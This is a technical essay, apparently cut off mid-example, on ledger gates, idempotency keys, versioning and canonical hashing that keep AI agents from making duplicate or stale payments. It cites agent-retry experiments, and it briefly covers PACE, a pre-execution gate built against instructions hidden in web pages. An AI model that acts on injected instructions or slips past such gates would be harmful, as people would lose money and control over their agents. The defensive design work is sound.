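1. **Issue.** The issuer recomputes σ from the full call, checks that eᵤ covers this action, user and budget, and creates a record in a ledger. The ledger accepts only one record for each pair (σ, eᵤ). If the agent asks again at 10:05, the issuer returns the record from 10:02, with no new budget. The record has a permanent identifier ν, an expiry time and b slots, each in the state Issued.
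2. **Prepare.** The gate checks the agent, the expiry time, the action and the versions. It then changes one slot from Issued to Prepared in a single indivisible operation that succeeds only if the slot is still Issued. If two agents try at once, only one gets the slot. The gate also computes a key for the sink, k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool), which is a hash of the record's identifier, the slot's number j and the tool.
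3. **Call.** The executing agent's call goes to the payment service together with k.
4. **Commit.** The payment service returns a receipt that includes k. The ledger checks that the keys match and marks the slot Committed.

If the receipt never arrives, the slot stays Prepared. Recovery uses the same slot to send the payment again, and k is the same because ν, j and the tool haven't changed. If the payment service has already paid, it returns its earlier result; otherwise it pays now. Either way, supplier A gets $500 once, and the gate doesn't need to determine what happened to the first request.

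Revoking the approval and preparing the slot both go through the ledger, so one of them comes first. If the manager revokes her approval before the slot is prepared, the payment can't start. Once the slot is prepared, the payment may already be on its way, and recovery continues with the existing key. An agent that delegates the job creates a child context under the same authorisation and sets aside part of its own budget for it, so the two agents can't each spend the full amount.

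Xu and colleagues summarise the guarantee as N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b. The number of slots issued can't exceed the budget b, because each pair of action and confirmation has only one record. Admitted calls can't outnumber issued slots, because each slot can be prepared only once. Effects can't outnumber admitted calls, because every retry of a slot carries the same key.

### What the guarantee depends on

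The last inequality holds only if the payment service honours the key, and the company often can't control whether it does. In Li's simulated services, only two of the eleven non-idempotent write operations accept a key, and Li considers even that generous compared with many real interfaces.

The other assumptions concern the company's own system. The ledger must never return to an earlier state. If an administrator restores a backup from 10:00, the record from 10:02 disappears and the manager's confirmation looks unused again. The conversion to canonical form must give equivalent calls the same σ. Users and agents must authenticate themselves, and the records must be impossible to forge.

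The confirmation event also needs a stable identifier. Suppose the manager clicks "confirm" once, but her browser submits the form twice. If the system creates a new eᵤ for each submission, the ledger will contain two valid records, and the agent can pay twice without breaking any rule. Xu and colleagues require every retry of the same confirmation prompt to return the same eᵤ, and they count a duplicated confirmation as a failure of the trusted components. CapLease can't detect this error, so the company has to prevent it when building the confirmation screen.

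### What Xu and colleagues tested

Their first experiment measured how often agents propose the same action again. They ran three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three random seeds, for the total of 10,152 runs mentioned earlier. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs, with rates from 36% to 44% across the model families. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart.

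Every run behind the 39.8% contained an uncertain outcome by design, and the four kinds were equally common, so the figure does not estimate how often agents at work ask to pay twice. The rate per payment would be far lower in a company where most payments get a clear reply. A second proposal leads to a double payment only if the first one succeeded and both the gate and the sink let the second through.

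The 58% after lost acknowledgements can't be compared directly with the 0.5% that Li found for frontier models, because Xu and colleagues counted proposals while Li counted duplicated effects. Li's agents also had tools for looking up earlier actions, and their tasks ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check can resolve. How often agents make the same request twice depends on the model, its tools and its instructions, so neither study's figure can be assumed to hold for a particular company.

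The second experiment compared CapLease with other defences in 282 workflows. Each workflow included an unauthorised first action, a change of parameters after approval, a request for a fresh token under the old approval, and a second use of the same token. Progent applies programmable rules about an agent's privileges, PACT tracks where each argument came from, and AIRGuard checks authority at the moment of action. The table shows how often each failure got through.

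| System | Unauthorised first action | Changed parameters | Fresh token for an old approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Counting uses, no permission check | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with a permission check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
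| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures of 100% in the fourth column follow from what the systems are for. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard decide whether an action is allowed, but they don't count how often it has happened, so they allow a repeat of any action they allowed once. The comparison is good evidence that a company needs both a permission check and a count of uses, but it doesn't tell us much about the quality of the rival systems.

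The last row matters more for anyone building a gate. Xu and colleagues built Server Ledger with the same records and state changes as CapLease. CapLease gives the executing agent a signed document that sets out the authorisation, while Server Ledger keeps the authorisation on the server and gives the agent only a reference to it. The two did equally well in every replay test, so the signed document adds nothing to the protection against double payments. A company with one central gate could get the same protection from an ordinary database that enforces one record per action and confirmation. The signed document could still be useful where separate systems propose, approve and carry out actions, because each can inspect the limits of the approval.

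Xu and colleagues also stress-tested the ledger by killing and restarting processes according to 12,000 schedules that covered twelve points of failure. No revoked or spent approval became usable again, the gate never admitted too many calls, and with an idempotent sink no effect happened twice. With a sink that ignored the key, duplicates appeared when the crash fell between the effect and the receipt, as the theory predicts. There was no overspending in 7,896 instances with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10. All 1,128 legitimate budgets could be spent in full, so the gate did not prevent overspending simply by refusing every call. The whole sequence of steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

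These results support the claim that the prototype follows its protocol. They can't show much about deployed agents, since the authors chose the faults, ran the database themselves and supplied a sink that honoured its keys perfectly. In deployment, a payment service may forget a key after a day, and a manager may confirm the same payment twice because nobody told her that the first one went through, but the 12,000 schedules include neither case.

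### Idempotency keys at payment services

The sink's side is easier to examine because payment companies publish their rules. The client, the program that sends the request, normally chooses the key. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* recommends a long random identifier. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* adds the option of deriving the key from an object such as a shopping cart, so that submitting the same cart twice gives the same key.

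If a client resends an idempotency key with the same parameters, version 1 of Stripe's API returns the stored reply to the first request, even if that reply was a server error. Version 2 instead tries to finish requests that failed. If the first request is still running, the client gets a conflict error and should wait before sending the same key again. Stripe warns that sending a new key at this point could start a second operation.

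Services differ in how they handle a key reused with different parameters. Stripe rejects the request. Before the change recorded in Stripe's *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015), it rejected a reused key only if the key was sent to a different endpoint, for example first for a charge and then for a refund. Amazon Pay's *Idempotency* and Cash App's documentation also describe an error. PAYONE, according to its *Idempotent requests*, treats all requests with the same key as attempts at the same request, even if their contents differ.

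Rejection is much safer for an agent. Suppose it pays invoice 17 and then mistakenly uses the same key for invoice 18. If the request includes the invoice number, Stripe returns an error and someone can correct the key. Under PAYONE's rule, the agent gets the result of the first payment and may report invoice 18 as paid. Stripe will also return the first result if the request contains only the payee and the amount, and both are the same for the two invoices.

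The services also differ in how long they store a key. Nuvei and Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* give the shortest periods. Adyen and TrueLayer's *Add idempotency to your payments requests* allow days or weeks.

| Service | How long it keeps a key |
|---|---|
| Nuvei | 15 minutes |
| Chargebee | 30 minutes |
| Stripe, version 1 | At least 24 hours |
| PAYONE | At least 24 hours |
| Adyen | At least 7 days |
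| Stripe, version 2 | 30 days |
| TrueLayer | 30 days |
| Cash App | At least 30 days |
| Amazon Pay | Indefinitely |

Once Nuvei or Stripe has deleted a key, it treats a request with that key as new. This matters more for agents than for most programs, because an agent's task can stop for days while the agent waits for a person. If the agent pays supplier A through Stripe on Friday, loses the reply and resumes on Monday, retrying with the old key may pay the supplier again. Stripe tells clients not to retry after 24 hours with either the old key or a new one. They should look up the payment instead, and contact Stripe's support if they still can't establish what happened.

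A gate that follows CapLease's protocol should therefore store the sink's time limit with each slot. Until that limit expires, recovery can resend the payment automatically. After that, if a slot is still Prepared, someone has to check whether the money moved. Xu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the sink enforces the key, so in practice it lasts only as long as the sink stores the key.

A service can also treat a retry as a new request if it arrives through a different region. Adyen doesn't check for duplicate keys across regions. In an example from Cash App's documentation, a client creates a payment through one region, retries through another, and ends up with two payments. The gate should record the region with the key and send every retry through that region.

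A common standard would remove some of these differences, but none exists yet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, announced the first working-group version of its Idempotency-Key draft in July 2021 (*I-D Action*, 2021). Jena and Dalal's seventh revision expired in April 2026. The eighth followed on 22 October 2026 and expires on 25 April 2027. The draft is still a working-group document, and its wording on how a server should answer a retry after the original request has finished is still open for discussion.

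In the current draft, Jena, Dalal and Tishkin leave the choice of key to the client and recommend a random identifier. A client must not reuse a key with different contents, and a server should answer such a request with error 422. If a retry arrives while the original request is still running, the server should return error 409. They tell servers to publish how long keys last but set no minimum. To detect a key reused with different contents, servers may also compute a fingerprint from all of the request's contents or from selected fields. A server that selects only the payee and the amount would not detect a change from invoice 17 to invoice 18, so someone still has to decide which fields matter. They also warn that a client can't assume a server will honor the key at all, so the gate's operator has to check each sink's documentation.

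### Who should choose the key

A useful key stays the same through every retry and changes whenever someone decides to make another payment. A random identifier meets both conditions if a program creates it when the decision is made and saves it. If a language model writes the key as part of its request, both conditions depend on what the model happens to write.

Li's results show what happens when the first condition fails. Agents nearly always kept a key they had already used, and none of those 432 resent requests caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action happened twice. The suffix correctly marked the request as a retry, but the service only checks whether the keys match, so it treated the request as new. In the other 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate.

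There is a fair case that models do this job well enough. In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol, making keys available for every action reduced duplicates to 0% in four different agent programs, without any wrapper to manage the keys. Across four models, it cut duplicates from 61% to 9% for late requests, and from 74% to 7% when the network delivered a successful request twice, a fault that produces no error for the agent to notice. Most of the benefit came from the services accepting keys at all.

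Even so, the gate is a better place to create keys. Li's tasks were short to medium in length, and an agent that resumes from an old checkpoint may have no earlier key to copy. A model can also fail the second condition. If it names its key `supplier-a-500` for invoice 17, it may well choose the same name for invoice 18, and the sink may then return the wrong receipt. Li recommends that the software around the model fix one key for each intended action and replace whatever key the model supplies on a retry. CapLease gets the same result by deriving the key from the ledger's record instead of taking it from the model.

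Having ordinary software generate the key isn't enough if each retry gets a new one. Stripe's client libraries can generate keys and retry requests automatically, but each key covers only the attempts within one call to the library. Almost every retry by an agent is a separate call, so if the tool doesn't supply its own key, the retry gets a new one and the sink treats it as an unrelated payment. Stripe therefore tells developers whose programs retry across separate calls or restarts to create the key themselves, save it and send it with every attempt.

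### When the user wants the same payment twice

Suppose the manager wants to pay supplier A two deposits of $500, one for each of two machines, and supplier A hasn't issued invoices yet. The agent's two calls have the same payee, amount and currency. Nothing in the second call distinguishes it from a retry of the first, so the gate can't release it based on the call alone.

A key computed only from the call's contents blocks the second deposit, and adding the time doesn't solve the problem. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, the wrapper around the tool computes the key, so the model doesn't choose it, but the key includes a coarse timestamp. Two deposits within the same period get the same key, and a sink that enforces the key pays only one. The timestamp also changes whether or not anyone has decided to make another payment, so a retry of the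 first deposit in the next period gets a new key and can pay it twice.

CapLease allows the second deposit if the manager confirms again. The new confirmation event gives the ledger a second record, with its own slot and key for the sink. This event must come from the confirmation screen after an authenticated user has acted. If the agent could create the event, it could authorise another deposit after losing track of the first.

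But a new event doesn't prove that the manager wanted a second payment. Suppose the first payment goes through but the agent never receives the reply, so it asks her to confirm "$500 to supplier A" because the payment seems to have failed. She agrees, thinking she is helping the first payment go through. The system records a new confirmation, opens a new slot and pays again. Every record is correct, but supplier A has been paid $500 too much. Requiring stable identifiers doesn't prevent this, since the manager did answer two different prompts.

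The second approval therefore has to refer to the first. Before asking for it, the gate can look for earlier payments with the same action identity and show them to her, for example "You approved $500 to supplier A at 10:02, and the bank has not confirmed it. Do you want to retry that payment or make another one?" If she chooses to retry, the gate resumes the existing slot with its old key. If she chooses another payment, the gate creates a new confirmation event and records which payment it adds to, perhaps with a label such as "second machine". She has to answer this short question only when a matching payment exists.

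Where a business object already separates the two payments, the gate should use it. Two purchase orders, one for each machine, would do what the labels do. Stripe's advice to derive a key from a shopping cart works because a retry uses the same cart and a new purchase normally has a new one. It stops working if the agent creates the carts. An agent that restarts its task may fill a second cart with the same goods, which changes the key even though nobody decided to buy them twice.

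The manager could also approve both deposits at once, with a budget of two. CapLease then opens two slots under one confirmation, each with its own key. This caps the total at $1,000, but if the first slot is Prepared and has no receipt, an identical call could be a retry of the first deposit or a request for the second. If both deposits are due on the same day, a wrong guess by the gate does little harm, because the company owes both. If $500 is due in October and $500 in November, a wrong guess could send November's money a month early. Xu and colleagues' budget tests checked that totals stayed within the limit, but a payment from the wrong slot doesn't change the total. The gate can avoid the problem by refusing to open a second slot until the first has a definite outcome. Alternatively, the manager can approve one payment labelled "October" and one labelled "November", so that a retry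 in October can only resume October's slot.

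## When a newer action supersedes an older one

Suppose supplier A changes banks while the payment for invoice 17 is still in the gate's queue. The manager has already approved $500 to the old account, X, and she now tells the agent to pay account Y instead. Call these instructions version 1 and version 2. As in the discount example, neither single-use rule blocks version 1 while the invoice is unpaid, so the money could go to an account that supplier A may no longer use.

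The gate needs a supersession rule, which consists of two tests. Do the instructions concern the same slot, and which of them is later? To apply the tests, the gate computes a slot key s(a) for each instruction a and reads its version number v(a). Instruction b supersedes a when s(a) = s(b) and v(b) > v(a). The gate stores the current version number for each slot and releases only an instruction that carries that number. (CapLease also has "slots", but each of those is one permitted use of an approval.)

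The first test compares keys for equality, just as the gate does when it looks for repeats. The second depends on order, because if version 2 supersedes version 1, the reverse can't be true. A gate that identifies the slot correctly can still block the wrong instruction if it gets the order wrong.

### How supersession differs from repeats, revocation, expiry and refunds

A repeat rule refuses the newer request, based on what has already happened or may have happened. A supersession rule refuses the older request, and it applies even when nothing has happened yet.

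Revocation withdraws an approval without replacing it, so if the manager only revokes version 1, invoice 17 stays unpaid. Supersession replaces one instruction with another, and the gate should withdraw the old one and install the new one in a single step. If the manager revokes version 1 and the system crashes before it records version 2, nobody pays the invoice. If she approves version 2 first, both versions can run until she revokes version 1.

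Expiry depends only on time. An approval valid until Friday can be out of date on Tuesday, so a short expiry time reduces the risk from version 1 but doesn't remove it. A refund reverses a completed effect. Once the $500 has reached account X, version 2 can't stop it, and the company has to recover the money through a new action that needs its own approval.

An approval can also become outdated without anyone issuing a new instruction. In *After 'Allow'*, Muro describes a hypothetical $42,000 supplier payment that passes every policy check. Three minutes later the company puts the supplier under fraud review, and two minutes after that the queued payment reaches execution. A supersession rule would not stop the payment, because no newer version of it exists. Muro instead asks whether a change affects something the decision relied on, as the fraud review does and a new chief executive at the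 supplier usually doesn't.

When the gate releases a payment, it must also check that there is still no later version. Sometimes it can't, because the record of versions is unreachable. Muro lets each organisation choose whether to proceed, hold, refuse or ask a person, as long as it decides in advance. Das is stricter and never lets a timeout or network failure count as permission. The strict rule seems better for supplier payments, since a short delay normally costs less than recovering money from the wrong account.

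### Which fields belong in the slot key

Suppose the designer builds the slot key from the payee, the account and the invoice number. Version 1 has account X and version 2 has account Y, so their slot keys differ. The gate counts two slots with one current version each. It releases both payments, and Supplier A receives $1,000 for a $500 invoice.

A slot key must leave out every field that an amendment may change. Otherwise the amendment opens a new slot, and the old version stays current in the original one. For an invoice, the key must therefore omit the account, amount, currency, payment date and tool. It may also have to omit the payee, because if supplier A sells the debt to a finance company, the amended instruction names a different payee for the same invoice. That leaves the invoice number and the company that issued the invoice, which is needed because another supplier may use the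 same number.

A single-use key may need the fields that the slot key leaves out. For example, CapLease's action identity includes the complete arguments, so versions 1 and 2 have separate records, each allowing one use. The gate would admit both unless the manager revoked the first approval before the gate prepared that payment. A company that uses CapLease also needs a record of slots if it wants amendments to supersede earlier versions.

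The slot can also be too broad. If the key contains only the supplier, the gate treats "pay supplier A's invoice 18" as a newer version of "pay supplier A's invoice 17" and drops the older payment, even though the company owes both. This error is harder to notice than a false repeat, which blocks a request someone has just made, because the new request succeeds and an older one disappears from the queue. The manager may not find out until supplier A sends a reminder.

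Some amendments change the identifier. If supplier A cancels invoice 17 and reissues it as 17-R, a key made from the invoice number will not link the two. To link them, the gate can give each slot its own number and require every amendment to include it. Since the agent may have lost that number, the confirmation screen could list the pending payments to supplier A so that the manager can choose which of them, if any, the new instruction replaces. She would also see if invoice 17 was about to be dropped by mistake.

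### How the gate knows which version is later

The simplest method is to keep a counter for each slot. The first instruction gets number 1, and each amendment by an authenticated person raises the number by one. Authentication matters because fraudsters often send messages announcing new bank details.

The version number must belong to the person's decision, not the agent's request. Suppose an agent resumes from an old checkpoint and asks again to pay account X. If the gate numbered requests as they arrived, the repeated request would become version 3 and supersede the manager's correction.

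Even when no agent is involved, an instruction can arrive after one that was sent later, so arrival order is unreliable. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. Programs can also pause at any point, occasionally for minutes, while they clean up memory or wait for a disk.

Timestamps can put versions in the wrong order because computer clocks disagree and can jump. If version 2 comes from a computer whose clock is ten minutes slow, it may carry an earlier time than version 1. Kleppmann gives the example of Redis, a database that measured expiry times with a system clock that could move forwards or backwards when a time server or an administrator corrected it. Checking the time just before acting doesn't help, because the program can pause between the check and the action. Kleppmann would use clocks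 only for timeouts, where a wrong reading can slow the system down but shouldn't cause a wrong decision.

A counter avoids these problems only if it never goes backwards. According to the programmer antirez, when several machines run the counter together, every new number must exceed all earlier ones, and the system must never issue a number twice, even if the network splits or machines fail. The system may stop issuing numbers when it can't reach a majority of its machines. For a gate, that would mean amendments sometimes have to wait.

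A policy epoch is a counter for a whole set of rules. Das's draft recommends tying each permission to the current policy and revocation epochs, giving the example of a $500 refund under policy epoch 481. When the company moves to epoch 482, every permission from epoch 481 becomes stale. That makes sense after a change to the company's spending limits, but it would be a clumsy way to correct one supplier's bank account, since it would also void the approvals for all other payments.

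Das also requires that changing an important attribute of an action invalidate any permission already issued. This stops the agent from using the approval of version 1 to pay account Y, but it doesn't block version 1 itself, because that version's attributes haven't changed.

The gate can also compare state digests, which are hashes of the data an instruction relied on. If the digest in an instruction differs from the digest of the current data, the data has changed. But hashes have no order, so two digests alone don't show which is newer. And if the manager changes the account from X to Y and then back to X, the payment details have the same hash as at the start, so an approval from before both changes looks current again. A counter would be at 3 by then, which would show that the approval is out of date. The designer can give a digest the same protection by including the counter in the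 hashed data.

### Amendments that collide, change one field or come too late

Suppose two managers open version 1 at the same time. One changes the account to Y and saves the instruction as version 2. The other reduces the amount to $450 and saves her copy, which still names account X. If the gate simply gives each new instruction the next number, hers becomes version 3 and the company pays $450 to the old account. The gate has ordered the versions correctly, but version 3 has undone a correction that the second manager never saw.

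The gate can prevent this by requiring the author of every amendment to name the version they started from. The second manager names version 1, but the current version is 2, so the gate rejects her amendment and she has to look again.

Automatically merging the two edits gives the right result for the account and the amount, but it can fail when fields depend on each other. If one manager changes the currency to euros and another changes the amount to 450, meaning dollars, the merged instruction pays €450, which neither of them approved. The gate should turn each partial amendment into a complete instruction, show it to the approver, and make it current only when she confirms it.

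An amendment may also split a payment. For example, version 2 might replace a $500 payment with $250 now and $250 next month. The two new payments share a version number but need separate single-use records. An old request for the full $500 fails the version test, and a repeated request for the first $250 fails the single-use test.

Version 2 may also reach the gate after version 1 has left it. What the gate should do depends on what has happened to the first payment:

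- **Still queued.** The gate makes version 2 current and refuses version 1.
- **Sent, outcome unknown.** The $500 may be on its way, so releasing version 2 could pay the invoice twice. The gate should hold version 2 and try to cancel the first payment or find out what became of it.
- **Rejected by the bank.** The gate can release version 2.
- **Completed.** Version 2 comes too late to replace anything. If supplier A can still use account X, the company has settled the invoice and should close version 2. Otherwise it has to recover the money before paying account Y.

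The gate therefore has to read both the single-use record and the version number. It must also accept amendments and release payments through the same indivisible operation. Otherwise, it could check version 1, accept version 2 a moment later, and then release version 1 based on the earlier check.

Some payment services reject a reused idempotency key if the parameters differ, which could provide an extra safeguard. If the gate derives the key from the slot, both versions have the same key, and such a service will execute at most one of them while it stores the key. However, it may execute the older version, and reusing the key this way goes against the IETF's draft standard, which prohibits reusing a key with different contents.

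### Four systems that already replace older instructions

Designers of blockchains, databases and web services have had to solve the same problem, and they have chosen different slots and orders.

| System | Slot | What determines the order |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | The sender's account and nonce | The fee, while the transaction is pending |
| Bitcoin | Each input that a transaction spends | The fee; originally a sequence number |
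| Fencing tokens | The locked resource | A counter in the lock service |
| ETags | The web address of the resource | The order in which the server accepts changes |

#### Ethereum

Each account on the Ethereum blockchain numbers its transactions in sequence with a counter called a nonce. The network executes an account's transactions in order and uses each nonce once. To replace a pending transaction, the sender signs another with the same nonce and a higher fee, and nodes normally keep the one that pays more. Once a block includes either transaction, the other can never run.

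The slot contains no details of the payment, so a replacement can change the recipient, the amount or both. A sender can also cancel a payment by replacing it with a zero-value transfer to its own account. But the nonce only marks a transaction's place in the sender's queue and doesn't identify what the payment is for. If an agent loses track of its pending payment for invoice 17 and creates it again, its software will probably use the next nonce, and the network will then carry out both transactions.

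#### Bitcoin

A Bitcoin transaction spends inputs, which are sums that the sender received in earlier transactions and can spend only once. Bitcoin Core's *Mempool Replacements*, a policy document for the network's main software, says that two transactions conflict if they share at least one input. If an agent pays again from a different input, the transactions don't conflict and both payments can go through, as on Ethereum.

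*Opt-in Full Replace-by-Fee Signaling* (Harding and Todd, 2015), also known as BIP 125, sets out the best-known replacement rules, which cover Bitcoin transactions. They apply only while a transaction is in a node's mempool, its list of transactions not yet included in a block. The sender must have marked the original as replaceable. The replacement must pay at least the combined fees of the transactions it replaces, plus a charge for its own transmission. At 1 satoshi (the smallest unit of bitcoin) per byte, that charge is 500 satoshis for a 500-byte replacement.

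Newer software no longer requires the signal. Bitcoin Optech's *Replace-by-fee (RBF)* describes "full" replacement, which lets a sender replace any pending transaction, with or without the signal. According to release notes quoted in Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Core V29 Ends Battle Dating Back To Satoshi*, full replacement became the default in version 28 of Bitcoin Core, and version 29 removed the option to turn it off.

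Bitcoin's first design ordered versions of a transaction by a sequence number, much like the counter proposed here for invoices. Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, later removed the feature. Harding and Todd explain that senders didn't have to pay a higher fee for a replacement, so miners, who choose which transactions go into a block, had no direct incentive to include it. Nothing limited how much network capacity senders could use on replacements. A counter works only if whoever enforces it has a reason to follow it. A company that runs its own gate has that reason, so it can use a counter without anything like a fee.

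People have proposed other rules for when one Bitcoin transaction can replace another. Bitcoin Wiki's *Transaction replacement* lists a "first-seen" policy, under which nodes keep the first version and refuse amendments. Under a time-based variant, nodes allow a replacement only if no miner has included the first version after a certain number of blocks. Harding and Todd describe a compromise called First Seen Safe, in which a replacement had to pay every original recipient at least as much as before. This protected recipients who relied on the first version, but each replacement needed an extra input, which made transactions larger and could reduce privacy.

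A gate can limit amendments in a similar way with little extra work. For example, it might let the agent change the payment date without approval but require the manager's approval for a new account.

Bitcoin also shows how to handle an instruction that covers several slots. Suppose one transaction spends input p, another spends input q, and a third spends both. The third conflicts with each of the first two, but those two don't conflict with each other. Sharing an input is therefore not transitive, so a single slot key per transaction can't represent it. The solution is to treat each input as its own slot, so that the third transaction occupies two.

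A batch call that pays invoices 17 and 18 likewise occupies two slots. If the manager amends only invoice 17 and the gate refuses the whole batch, someone has to reissue the payment for invoice 18. A new version should also cancel actions that depend on the old one. When a Bitcoin node replaces a transaction, it also drops any pending transactions that spend the old transaction's outputs, up to a total of 100. Similarly, if version 1 came with an email telling supplier A to expect money in account X, version 2 should cancel that email.

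#### Fencing tokens

Programs that share a file often use a lock, which allows only one of them to work on the file at a time. The lock usually expires after a set period, so a crashed program can't hold it forever. Kleppmann describes a case where this goes wrong. Client 1 gets the lock, then pauses until after the lock expires. Client 2 gets the lock and writes to the file. Client 1 then resumes as if it still held the lock and overwrites client 2's work.

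The remedy is a fencing token, a number that the lock service increases each time it grants the lock. Client 1 receives 33 and client 2 receives 34, and each sends its number with every write. When client 1's late write arrives, the storage server has already processed number 34, so it rejects number 33. The server has to make this check itself, because a client that has paused may not detect that its lock has expired.

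Hazelcast, a data platform, offers locks of this kind. etcd, a database that programs use to coordinate their work, comes with a small demonstration in which the user revokes the first client's lock and lets the second client write. When the first client tries to write, the storage program rejects the write because the version number differs from the stored one.

For an invoice, the gate must raise the slot's number as soon as the manager approves version 2, instead of waiting until someone tries to carry it out. In Kleppmann's example, the storage server rejects client 1's write, number 33, only because client 2's write, number 34, arrived first. If client 1's write had arrived first, the server would have accepted it. That may do little harm to a file, which client 2 can overwrite, but paying version 2 of an invoice doesn't undo a payment already made for version 1.

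#### Conditional updates

Web servers can label each version of a resource with an ETag, a short string that changes when the resource changes. To edit the resource, a client sends back the label it last received in the `If-Match` header. The server makes the edit only if the label still matches and otherwise returns error 412. If the two managers had edited invoice 17's payment instruction this way, the server would have rejected the second edit.

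The labels don't need to be in any order, because the server orders the changes by accepting them one at a time. But if it computes the labels by hashing the contents, an old label can reappear, just as a state digest can.

After a 412 error, the client should read the new version and reconsider its edit. An agent might instead fetch the new label and send the old edit again, which would pass the check and undo the other manager's correction. For payments, the gate should show the conflict to a person before it accepts another attempt.

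### How PACE rejects stale certificates

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies version checks to agents' tool calls. PACE is a gate that checks each call immediately before execution, designed to stop malicious text, such as instructions hidden in a web page, from causing harmful actions. For calls that go through its full check, it produces a certificate that records two counters. The execution version, σ, advances when the recorded data flows, their labels or the values in use change. The policy epoch, ε, advances when the company changes its rules, permissions, tool schemas or the code that connects the tools. Before sending the call, PACE compares both counters with their current values and cancels the attempt if either is out of date.

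The paper also specifies a stronger protocol for systems that run on several machines. Each certificate then carries a sequence number n, and the verifier stores the last number it accepted, n\*. It accepts a certificate only if all of these conditions hold, along with its checks on the content of the call:

- n equals n\* + 1
- σ and ε are current
- no other call is in progress
- the verifier has not already decided on this attempt

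The verifier raises n\* by one and reserves the system for this call in the same indivisible step. A certificate therefore fails if it refers to an old state or an old sequence number, or if the verifier has already accepted it. The system refuses a stale proposal rather than silently rebuilding it.

An example in the paper shows why checking the policy epoch isn't enough. While a shared file is harmless, PACE certifies a call that reads the file and sends it over the network. Before that call goes out, a second call writes a secret into the file. No rule has changed, so the epoch still matches, and an epoch check alone would let the first call send the secret. But the execution version has advanced, so checking σ detects the change. The reservation also stops the second call from running in between.

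Li and colleagues prove these properties under eight assumptions, including that nobody can forge the records or restore an earlier copy of them. But the software they evaluated doesn't include the stronger protocol and checks freshness only within a single process. In their main experiments, which tested resistance to malicious instructions, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons. Those experiments didn't measure how well it would handle outdated approvals.

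PACE's counters cover everything that happens in an episode, so its supersession slot is very broad. If the agent pays invoice 18, σ advances and a waiting certificate for invoice 17 becomes stale. This does little harm, because the agent can ask for a new certificate.

However, after the manager's correction, the agent could also ask again for version 1, the payment to account X, and the new certificate would carry the current values of σ, ε and n. The certificate would be fresh even though the instruction behind it is outdated. Whether the gate refuses the payment then depends on the permissions that PACE derives from the manager's authenticated request, so version 2 has to withdraw the permission to pay account X, not just add one for account Y. PACE already checks permissions for freshness against the state of the request, and a company could add its slot rule to that check.

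For the stronger protocol, Li and colleagues also assume that every relevant change either goes through the gate or advances σ. A change of bank details can easily break this assumption. If supplier A phones the accounts department to switch to account Y and nobody enters an amendment, version 1 remains current and the gate will release it.

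## The same call in another encoding: canonical forms and intent hashes

The gate converts each call to canonical form before hashing it, so that variants such as `500` and `500.00` get the same action key. Someone must decide which differences the conversion removes.

### What a general-purpose scheme removes

Agents usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. JSON allows many ways to write the same data. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020; RFC 8785) defines one fixed way. The RFC is informational, not an IETF standard, but several designs for agents build on it.

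A program that follows JCS deletes the spaces between elements, writes each number and piece of text in one standard way, and sorts the fields by name at every level. These steps don't depend on what a field means, so they work for any tool but leave many differences in place.

| Difference | Example | Does JCS remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing between elements | Line breaks after each field | Yes |
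| Field order | Payee before or after amount | Yes |
| Character codes | `\u20ac` and `€` | Yes |
| Format of a JSON number | `500.00` and `5e2` | Yes |
| Format of a number held as text | `"500.00"` and `"500"` | No |
| Date format | `10:02:00Z` and `10:02:00.000Z` | No |
| Unicode composition | `é` as one character or two | No |
| List order | Invoices 17 and 18, or 18 and 17 | No |
| Absent, empty or default field | No memo, or a memo of `null` | No |
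| Fresh request identifier | `pay-001` and `pay-002` | No |

JCS keeps list items in their original order because the order can matter. Swapping two invoices in a batch call doesn't change the result, but swapping two database commands might.

In Unicode, the standard for encoding text, `é` can be a single character or an `e` followed by an accent. The supplier name Café Noir can therefore be encoded in two ways that look identical on screen but give different hashes. Rundgren and colleagues require programs to preserve text exactly as received, so a gate that treats both versions as the same name has to convert them to one form in a separate step.

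Numbers can cause the opposite error. JCS uses double precision, the usual format for numbers in web software, which can't represent every whole number above about 9 quadrillion. If a payment number of 9007199254740993 arrives as a JSON number, a typical program reads it as 9007199254740992. Two otherwise identical payments with those numbers then have the same hash, and the gate refuses the second as a repeat. Rundgren and colleagues tell designers to store such numbers as text instead. They also expect applications to avoid double precision for money, because of rounding. But JCS doesn't change an amount stored as text, so `"500.00"` and `"500"` count as different.

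Whether omitting a field is the same as setting it to a default value or to `null` depends on the tool. JSON has no default values, so JCS produces different canonical forms for a call without a currency and one that specifies dollars, even if the payment tool assumes dollars. A payment with a `null` memo is probably the same as one with no memo. But in a tool that updates a supplier's record, setting the discount to `null` may mean "delete the discount", while omitting the field means "keep it".

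A general scheme also can't distinguish `reference`, which the agent makes up for each attempt, from `invoice`, which identifies a debt, because both fields contain short text. A gate that uses JCS alone will therefore miss many repeats, but it will seldom treat two different calls as the same if designers follow the advice on numbers.

### Hashing a payment step by step

Suppose the agent sends this call at 10:02:

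```
{"tool": "send_payment",
 "args": {"payee": "supplier-a", "amount": "500.00",
          "currency": "USD", "invoice": "17",
          "reference": "pay-001"}}
```

The reply never arrives, and at 10:05 the agent composes the call again:

```
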